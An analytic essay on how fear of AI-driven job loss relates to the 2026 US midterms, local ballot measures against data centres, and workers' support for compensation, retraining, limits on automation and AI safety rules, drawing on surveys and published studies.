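### What has happened to jobs so far

Hartley and colleagues also looked for actual job losses. They compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using technical scores to predict what share of each occupation's workers would use AI. Where predicted use was ten percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations and a worker's monthly chance of becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points, though either change could be due to chance.

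Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out." They are right about mass layoffs, but their estimates don't rule out a smaller effect. The range for unemployment extends to an increase of 0.37 percentage points. Only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so job losses could have risen by about a third. With another measure of exposure, from Anthropic, the estimate is a statistically significant 11% fall in job advertisements. Hartley and colleagues distrust this measure because it reflects actual use of AI, and firms already under pressure to cut costs may be the most eager to adopt AI.

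Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, from software developers to office clerks, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared the same on both measures as similar workers who did not. The study rules out average effects larger than 2% on either.

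The work was changing, though. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. A clerk in such an office can see software take over part of the job long before their pay changes, and so has reason to be afraid even if the official figures show no change.

Job losses may already have begun among people looking for their first job. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that employment of early-career Americans in AI-exposed occupations has fallen sharply since 2022. The same decline appears in Denmark, but firms that encourage their staff to use chatbots did not cut young workers' jobs any more than other firms. That counts against AI as the main cause, because firms that adopted it should then show the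 largest cuts.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss some of AI's effects on hiring. A marketing agency may stop hiring juniors because its clients now write their own advertisements with ChatGPT, whether or not the agency uses it. Another may hold back because its managers expect to need fewer people next year. The graduates these agencies don't hire would be worse off but would not appear in any count of layoffs.

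For most exposed workers, then, fear came before any job loss, at least until the end of 2025. The months just before the midterms are less certain. The advertisements that Hartley and colleagues studied end in February 2025 and their figures on job loss end late that year, while Gallup recorded the jump in worry between the autumns of 2025 and 2026. Workers may also have been reacting to other people's losses, since even those in stable offices could read about real layoffs. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several other large companies that have given AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025.

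### Most parties want more AI

German workers in polluting jobs had heard about climate policy for years, but they changed how they voted only when the AfD began to oppose it. Workers who fear AI similarly need a party that offers to do something about it before they can vote on that fear. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked for such parties in 1.5 million speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026.

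The study used a language model to identify speeches about AI and work and classify what each speaker proposed, then checked a sample against human coding. Only 5,317 speeches qualified. Based on the reported shares, the subject remained rare, growing from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026.

Of the responses that politicians mentioned, 55.2% were about enabling AI, for example through public investment or help for firms that adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. Only 27% of the regulation and restriction responses, or about 6% of all responses, were about safeguards against job displacement. The largest topic in that group was copyright and the creative industries.

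The radical left is the exception. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and it mainly called for regulation. Greens leaned the same way but proposed enabling AI about as often as regulating it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates but favoured adoption overall.

Radical-right parties talk about AI much as mainstream-right parties do. Both described it as an opportunity in more than 80% of speeches with a clear view and as a threat in about a third. This seems odd, because many studies link automation to radical-right votes. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that technology fits these parties' usual talk of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, while workplace regulation does not. A bookkeeper who fears AI and votes for the radical right is therefore probably not voting for a promise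 to slow it down, but may want to regain lost status or may blame immigrants, as other accounts of the radical-right vote suggest.

Parliamentary speeches are an imperfect guide to what voters hear. Candidates may say things at rallies that nobody says in Congress, and parties in government, which tend to favour adoption, have reasons to sound confident. Chueri and Törnberg also think the pattern could change quickly once people can see workers being displaced. Compensation may be rare for now only because few voters have lost anything to be compensated for.

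Senator Bernie Sanders warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. But most of the public had not linked the issue to a party. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

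### A gap between Democrats and Republicans

Fear of AI has recently begun to differ by party. In *The Politics of AI*, the economists Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis report that Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk to their jobs through 2025, but differed by 4.2 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026. Differences in education and occupation explain why the parties use AI differently, but they don't explain this gap.

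Democrats probably fear AI more than Republicans do. In a poll Axios (2026) reported in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. More Republicans than Democrats also said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

The gap more likely arose because people adjusted their fears to their politics than because fear turned them into Democrats. It appeared within a few months, while the jobs of Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Opinion on free trade split in the same way after Trump's 2016 campaign. If a lifelong Democrat becomes more afraid of AI because Democrats around her are talking about it, the gap widens but her vote doesn't change. The evidence for the gap also comes from a single quarter. Other surveys reviewed by Brookings, a US think tank, give mixed results on how the parties' voters differ on AI, though one found support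 for regulation among both.

### One per cent of votes, 40 of 41 ballots

AI was near the bottom of voters' priorities before the midterms. In May 2026, 1% of likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make it the top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

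Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. The Associated Press report on its own voter poll, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026), attributes the Republican losses to rising prices. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who told a webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote."

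On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. The count comes from Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full or partial ban | 17 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
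| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or approval of a particular site or project | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the exception, and its measure would also have applied to other kinds of development.

The 40 to 1 result makes the opposition look more national than it was. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, including four in the city of Wilmington, and nine of the 40 victories were on non-binding questions. The tally also counts each contest equally, regardless of how many people live in the area. Places usually hold such a vote because a company wants to build nearby or because residents have organised against it, so the results are weak evidence about towns where nobody has proposed a data centre.

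But the opposition extended beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities nationwide opposed a data centre in their own community. Data centres were also a major factor for over half of voters, which seems impossible to reconcile with Cygnal's 1%.

The questions were probably different. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal gave people a list of issues and asked which had driven their vote, so they would have picked AI only if it mattered more to them than prices, immigration and the other issues listed. By contrast, voters can call any number of issues a major factor. A woman who votes mainly because of grocery prices but also dislikes a data centre planned nearby would be in CBS's majority, while Cygnal would count her under prices.

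### Jobs, bills, water and land

Opposition to data centres is a reaction to anticipated automation only if it comes from an expectation of job losses, such as a fear that AI will replace accountants. Opposition over higher electricity bills doesn't count, even if the bills are higher because of AI.

No pollster appears to have separated opponents worried about jobs from those worried about bills, water or land, so the share worried about jobs is unknown. The measures suggest that opponents worry about local effects. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, wants financial guarantees from developers who seek certain tax incentives. None of the conditions Bonatesta describes concerns workers whom AI might replace.

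However, a local law does not reliably show why people supported it. A town can regulate land and water, but it cannot stop an insurance company in another state from automating its claims department. Residents who are angry about AI and jobs may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of the industry they can influence.

People at Mills's webinar reported both sorts of motive. They mentioned electricity bills, water and the environment, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School warned against dismissing those objections as irrational. He also thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres soulless places where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether the centres would be used to spy on them. The complaint about empty buildings is partly about jobs, but about jobs that a data centre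 fails to bring to the town rather than jobs that AI may take away.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard more direct fears from young union members in Michigan, who were worried about the careers they were just starting. But he thought most voters were angry about a general loss of control rather than any one thing AI had done. These accounts are useful because they come from people who spent months listening to voters, but they don't measure how common each view was.

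Researchers could test this better with an experiment. They could describe the same building to every participant, with the same demand for power, water and land, but tell half that it will run AI and half that it will store photographs and stream films. Any extra opposition in the AI group would come from feelings about AI. Asking participants about their own job risk would then show whether the most threatened workers reacted most.

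Until somebody does this, the ballot results are strong evidence that people in these places did not want data centres, but weak evidence that they feared for their jobs.

### Why a common opinion may not change party choice

A ballot measure asks about one thing. A voter who slightly dislikes data centres and a voter who hates them cast the same vote, and neither has to give up anything else to do so. Choosing between candidates means weighing every issue at once. A simple model of that choice is:

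Democratic advantage = Σₖ wₖ × (Dₖ − Rₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight, or salience, a voter gives to issue k, and Dₖ and Rₖ are scores out of ten for how well each candidate matches the voter's views on that issue. The voter picks the Democrat if the total is positive.

Suppose a voter gives prices a weight of 0.5, immigration 0.3 and AI 0.2. She scores the Democrat 6 and the Republican 3 on prices, and the Democrat 3 and the Republican 7 on immigration. She is worried about AI but thinks both candidates would do little about it, so she gives each a 4. The Democrat's weighted lead is 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3, so she votes for the Democrat. AI doesn't affect the result, although she cares about it a good deal. If the Republican came out firmly against data centres and she raised his AI score to 8, the Democrat's lead would fall to −0.5 and she would vote for the Republican.

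The Pew result suggests that many Americans were in her position before the election. Groups linked to Leading the Future, a political network that AI investors funded with about $100 million, supported candidates from both parties, so the money did not help these Americans tell the parties apart either.

Candidates can also remove a difference between the parties by moving towards public opinion. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, although he had not seen their private polling. If he is right, public opinion affected politicians before anyone voted, and a study of votes alone would show no effect.

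Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. CBS News also writes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents of data centres voted for them.

That pattern could appear even if the issue changed no votes. Suppose 70% of voters oppose a local data centre, and 56% of those opponents vote Democratic, compared with 46% of everyone else. Democrats then win 53% of the vote and a majority of the opponents. This could happen if Democrats were simply a little more likely to dislike data centres and everyone voted as they would have anyway. Showing that the issue helped Democrats would require finding voters who moved to them because of it. Most Republicans opposed data centres and still voted Republican, which suggests that such voters were not common.

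If AI was the deciding issue for 1% of voters, and they all chose the Democrat instead of splitting evenly, the Democratic share would have risen by half a point. That is more than enough to change the result of some close races, but far too little to explain a national victory.

### Reasons that voters do not give

The 1% figure counts only people who named AI, so it would miss anyone whom AI affected through another issue. A man who blames a data centre for his electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that he voted on the cost of living. An accountant who expects software to replace her might choose "jobs and the economy", which 10% of voters in the Echelon poll called the biggest issue. Research on misplaced blame suggests that others may have voted on immigration because automation made them feel less secure.

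Fear can also affect votes through the economy. Hartley and colleagues cite research showing that workers who expect to be laid off cut their spending before it happens. If enough accountants in a town fear losing their jobs to AI and put off buying a car, the local dealer has a bad year and may vote against the governing party. The accountants' fear would have changed a vote before any of them lost a job, though neither the dealer nor a pollster would know that AI was involved.

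Nobody has measured how large these effects were in 2026, and the polls' inability to detect them is no reason to assume they were large. Voters' stated reasons can also overstate an issue's influence, since some of those who called data centres a major factor would have chosen the same candidate if nobody had ever built one.

The midterms are especially hard to interpret because most explanations would produce the same result. Republicans held the White House, so voters angry about prices had a reason to choose Democrats, as did voters who wanted to punish the government for AI. Workers who feared AI were probably more likely to be Democrats already. The vote totals would look much the same whether fear of AI moved half a million people or nobody. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a survey that had asked workers about their job risk before the campaign and then recorded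 whether the same people changed parties between 2024 and 2026.

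## What threatened workers ask for, and whether AI policy can pass

Fear of AI can affect policy even if it changes few votes, because governments also respond to polls, protests and organised groups. But it is not obvious which policy a frightened worker would support. An accountant who expects software to take over her job might want better unemployment benefits, retraining for other work, or a rule that stops her employer from replacing her.

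### Benefits as insurance

According to the older insurance argument, workers who fear losing their jobs should want more redistribution. Thewissen and Rueda (2019) apply this argument to automation in *Automation and the Welfare State*. People with high incomes are normally less keen on redistribution because they pay more of the cost, but they also have more to lose. Thewissen and Rueda therefore expect the risk of automation to increase support for redistribution most among well-paid routine workers.

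They tested the basic claim with about 65,000 survey answers from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. Among people with similar incomes and education, those in more routine occupations agreed more. The predicted gap between office clerks, the most routine occupation, and general managers, the least, is about 0.16 points. That is small, but slightly larger than the gap between unemployed people and everyone else (0.14).

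Some of this support may be a reaction to jobs already lost. When Thewissen and Rueda account for unemployment in each broad occupational group, the estimated effect of routine work falls by about 43%. The rest could be anticipation, though the study did not measure whether people expected a machine to replace them.

### Slowing technology down

For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 members of the Spanish workforce at the end of 2018 and asked a third of them directly how they expected technological change to affect their own job prospects. About 53% of those asked expected good effects and 19% expected bad ones. Once the analysis controlled for broad occupation, income and type of contract, a routine-work score like Thewissen and Rueda's did not clearly predict who was worried. The clerks in the European data may therefore have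 wanted redistribution for reasons unrelated to automation.

Worried workers in Spain showed little sign of supporting higher unemployment benefits or social spending more than others did, but they were more likely to want the government to slow the adoption of technology at work. An experiment in the same survey, which Haslberger and colleagues cite, had similar results. Gallego and colleagues suggest that workers may prefer keeping a job to living on benefits, or may expect most of the money to go to other people.

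But among respondents who had not first been asked about any threat to jobs, fewer than 5% wanted the government to slow the adoption of technology, and 66% wanted it to speed adoption up. Suppose 15% of worried workers and 2% of other workers want slower adoption. Worried workers would be more than seven times as likely to want it, but if they are 19% of the workforce, total support would be only about 4.5%.

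American opinion in 2026 looks very different. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of polls by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, found that 57% of people thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. The advocacy group Working Families Power commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class voters, reported in The New Republic, in which 60% wanted a pause on building data centres and large majorities wanted companies to give notice before replacing workers with AI. None of these questions matches the Spanish one, but the Spanish survey took place four years before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to how many workers want restrictions now.

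People who want restrictions may not be the ones who expect to lose their jobs. *Unpacking Technological Risks*, by Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, also used Spanish data but separated fear of replacement from "technostress", the strain of coping with new technology, and from general unease about technology at work. Fear of replacement went with modestly higher support for some redistribution. Technostress and general unease went with support for restrictions but not for redistribution. The 2018 survey asked about job prospects in general, so its worried group probably included many people who were uneasy about technology but did not fear being replaced.

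### Training

Politicians seem to find training easy to support, as Chueri and Törnberg found that parties of every family proposed it at similar rates in parliament. Threatened workers seem less enthusiastic. According to Chueri and Törnberg's summary, Busemeyer and co-authors found that workers facing automation risk tend to support compensation but not necessarily investment in skills. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, American workers did not become more willing to retrain when they learned that their jobs were at greater risk.

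Yet at least 80% of the working-class voters in the Working Families Power poll wanted government support for retraining. The results probably differ because of who pays. European Social Survey respondents were asked whether governments should spend more on training unemployed people if that meant lower unemployment benefits, and someone who expects to need those benefits soon has a good reason to say no. The American respondents wanted companies that replace workers to help pay for the programme. A voter can support that without giving up anything or planning to enrol.

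### What an income does not replace

A benefit can also fall short because it replaces only the wage. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to measure what else people get from work by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The Indian respondents were mostly graduates in office jobs, so they do not represent the country's workforce.

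Jacobs describes the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to leave a job as:

Income needed = salary + (N₁ − N₀) / α

N₁ is the non-monetary value of the job, N₀ is the non-monetary value of life without it, and α is how much the person values extra money. Suppose a librarian who earns £30,000 a year would need £33,000 a year to leave. If the library closes and the state replaces her whole salary, she still loses something she values at £3,000 a year.

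Only 26% of the workers Jacobs could classify valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. A third put meaning or learning first, 23% the company of other people, and 17% status. Even so, about 75% of all workers said they would leave for a guaranteed income no higher than their current salary, while 20% said they would refuse even 120% of that salary. These answers are compatible because the formula depends on how much more meaning or company the job provides than life without it. Many people who value meaning said they would use a basic income to volunteer or care for others.

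Workers who put status first would accept the least money to leave their jobs. Half of them would leave for 70% of their salary, while it would take 80% to persuade half of the workers motivated by pay and 90% to persuade half of those motivated by meaning. This seems to conflict with the status account of radical-right voting, in which benefits fail because they cannot restore a person's standing. But 55% of the status group said they would look for other paid work or start a business if they had a basic income. A bookkeeper replaced by software at age 55 may not have those options, and choosing to leave does not carry the humiliation of being replaced. The choice was also hypothetical, since no one in the survey had to give up a job.

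Jacobs also compared how likely people thought AI was to take their job with how they intended to vote. Perceived risk had no clear link with supporting right-wing or populist parties, whatever people valued about work. A large link is unlikely, because in each of the four groups, the upper end of the 95% range for a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was below 1.3 times the odds of supporting these parties. The measure combines right-wing and populist parties, so it could miss a move from one to the other.

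Workers can also expect to lose their job to AI without fearing the loss, so some of those whom surveys count as threatened may be looking forward to a better one. Among workers who thought AI would take their job, about half of those who valued work for something other than pay expected AI to increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued it for pay.

Americans seem to prefer work to payments. When Blue Rose asked in March 2026 how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs and 17% chose direct income support. Blue Rose did not tell respondents what the jobs would cost or what people would do in them, so the 54% figure probably overstates support for a real programme.

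### Whether benefits kept voters from populists

If lost income drives radical-right voting, generous benefits should reduce it. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, tested this with 20 waves of an international survey, comparing countries by their early retirement benefits, public services and labour market regulation. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Differences in compensation had little effect on either, and where spending and regulation did have an effect, they increased both kinds of voting.

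Gingrich argues that automation pulls voters left through material losses and towards the populist right through lost status. Benefits address only the material losses. This argument fits the results, but countries with generous welfare states differ in other ways too. Many have proportional elections, in which a small radical-right party can win seats, so angry workers there have an option that Americans may lack.

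Margalit found that support for American workers hurt by foreign competition softened the reaction against the president, while Gingrich found that neither benefits nor regulation reduced populist voting. Both findings can be right, because compensation might make people less angry with the government without changing how they feel about their place in society. Gingrich's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that job protection works where benefits fail. These findings are no reason to deny compensation to people who have lost their income, but a government that expects them to abandon populist parties in return will probably be disappointed.

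### Legislating before or after the losses

The insurance argument implies that the best time to pass compensation is before anyone knows who will need it. Suppose 100 clerks know that software will replace ten of them but not which ten. A £20,000 benefit for each of the ten costs £200,000, or £2,000 per clerk. A 10% chance of receiving £20,000 is also worth £2,000 on average, so any clerk who dislikes risk should support the policy. If the vote is held after the ten have lost their jobs, the other 90 would have to pay about £2,200 each for a benefit they will not receive. If they vote out of self-interest, the proposal loses by 90 to ten.

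That result depends on the clerks agreeing about the risk, because a majority can vote against the policy even when the average perceived risk is high. Workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey reported an average risk of 20%, which would comfortably pass the policy if every clerk shared it, but more than half of those who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%. A clerk who thinks the risk is 4% values the benefit at £800 and, unless very cautious, will not pay £2,000 for it.

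Stated fear is an uncertain basis for legislation. Blue Rose found 56% of people concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% concerned about losing one for any reason. Anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, so some of the concern must come from mentioning AI in the question.

The opposing view is that governments act only when losses are visible and the losers have organised. Brookings' *Automation presents a political challenge but also an opportunity* argues that politicians had little incentive to act sooner because most voters thought automation would take other people's jobs. It cites figures showing that 65% of Americans expected machines to take over much human work within 50 years, while 80% did not expect their own job to disappear. Brookings still favours acting early, partly because voters have no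 foreign group to blame for technological change, which could make it less divisive than trade.

Politicians in parliament hardly mention compensation, which is mostly what the opposing view predicts. But they already discuss how to speed up the adoption of AI, without waiting for losses to occur. Chueri and Törnberg point out that decisions about adoption help determine who wins and loses, and politicians can make these decisions before anyone has won or lost.

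Local limits on data centres also passed before AI had displaced many workers. The residents of an Ohio town knew which building they objected to and who their allies were. Copyright and the creative industries were the largest topic among the restrictions that politicians discussed, and writers and artists already had organisations to speak for them. A visible target and an existing organisation therefore seem to matter more than whether the losses have happened. Accountants who might lose their jobs in five years have no building to protest against, and many have no union.

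Both views about timing may be partly right. If the first ten dismissals lead the remaining clerks to raise their estimate of their own risk from 4% to 15%, the benefit becomes worth £3,000 to each of them, so the £2,200 price looks reasonable. Support for insurance would then peak after some people had lost their jobs but before the rest knew they were safe. That period could be short, particularly if well-paid workers soon find that AI has made them more productive.

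### Compensation, limits at work and safety rules

"AI policy" includes measures that would do very different things for the accountant:

| Policy | Examples | Effect if her firm automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | Replaces some of her pay |
| Limits on deployment at work | Notice periods, worker approval, automation taxes | May delay or prevent her replacement |
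| Safety rules for advanced systems | Outside audits, testing, security standards | None directly |

An AI system that passes a safety audit can still do a worker's job. It may even be a better substitute, since firms would rather hand their accounts to software they can trust. Fear of losing their jobs therefore gives workers a reason to support compensation or limits on AI at work, but not safety rules, unless those rules also slow AI down.

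The moratorium on new AI data centres that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 might slow automation indirectly. Scarcer computing power could make AI more expensive and delay some projects. But employers could still automate with existing servers or servers abroad, and the moratorium would not restrict how they use AI.

The proposal's advantage is that people can support it for unrelated reasons. Residents who worry about electricity bills, union members who worry about jobs, and people who think advanced AI is dangerous could vote for the same pause. That coalition has won many local ballots, but a national law is much harder to pass. The bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and if President Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. According to The New Republic, his administration has even tried to stop states from regulating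 AI.

Trump has been willing to make voluntary agreements about safety. He and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

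Neither step would protect anyone from being replaced. The accord also needed no vote in Congress, so it is weak evidence that a safety law could pass. But it suggests that safety measures can advance without a campaign by displaced workers if the companies are willing to accept them. Compensation is different because someone has to pay for it, and a rule against replacing staff would restrict what many customers want to buy AI for.

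Researchers do not yet seem to have tested directly whether job fears increase support for safety rules. Anelli and co-authors showed people videos of AI doing the core tasks of their jobs, and this raised support for regulating AI, but respondents may not have taken "regulating" to mean safety rules. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were also more pessimistic about its effect on their country's politics, which may suggest that some worries spread. Those who merely thought AI would replace their own job were less negative about its political effects than other workers, perhaps because many of them expected to do well. Even the first link may not mean that one fear causes another, because pessimistic people may give gloomy answers to every question about AI.

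Many people dislike the idea of very advanced AI, whatever they think about their jobs. In a January 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. These opinions may have little influence, since AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other over the previous year. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes experiments by University of Zurich political scientists in which more than 10,000 people in the US and UK were more concerned about present problems than future catastrophes. A campaign about jobs could therefore attract people who ignore warnings about catastrophe, but they might lose interest if the resulting law contained only safety audits.

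### Tariffs and immigration as substitutes

Job fears can turn people against trade and immigrants, so they can also lead to laws that have nothing to do with AI. Chaudoin and Mangini point out that a better safety net would help manufacturing workers whether automation or offshoring was the bigger threat, yet politicians keep arguing about which to blame. Even those who favour more generous transfers tend to want a retreat from globalisation too.

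A president can often raise tariffs without a new law, but a tax on automation would require Congress to pass one that defines automation. Politicians who benefit from fears of automation may also not want to restrict AI. Radical-right parties mostly support adopting it, so a worker who votes for one because automation has made him insecure is likely to get tighter immigration rules and wider use of AI.

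A tariff on cars would not help an accountant, but limits on foreign outsourcing or work visas would reduce competition for the jobs that remain. She might support those limits even if she knows that software is processing the invoices.

### Whether warnings help

Politicians who want any of these policies have to decide how strongly to warn about job losses. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement increased demand for political action. Granulo and colleagues found that people who read about AI replacing workers trusted democracy less than those who read about it creating jobs. A warning could therefore increase demand for a programme while reducing confidence in the government that would run it.

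Reassurance may be no better for trust. In a Blue Rose poll, 67% of people distrusted leaders' statements that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. In another Blue Rose poll, 79% worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. If so many people already doubt reassurances, offering them will not preserve much trust, and a government that does so could lose more trust later if the layoffs come.

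Some campaigners combine a warning about AI job losses with a promise to help displaced workers. After comparing more than 1,000 political videos, Blue Rose reported that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example combines a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years with a promise of a new job and up to $250,000 in protected income for anyone displaced. The tests measured support for a party immediately after viewing, not support for a law or trust in government. After such an extreme forecast, voters who still have their jobs in five years may also believe the next warning less.

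Low trust is a particular problem for insurance. The clerk who pays £2,000 now has to believe that a later government will pay the £20,000 when she needs it. A ban on a local data centre requires much less trust, because she can see whether anyone is building it. Warnings that damage trust could therefore move people away from compensation and towards restrictions, even if they increase demand for action. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning, telling half of them that a funded programme already exists, and asking which policy they would pay for.
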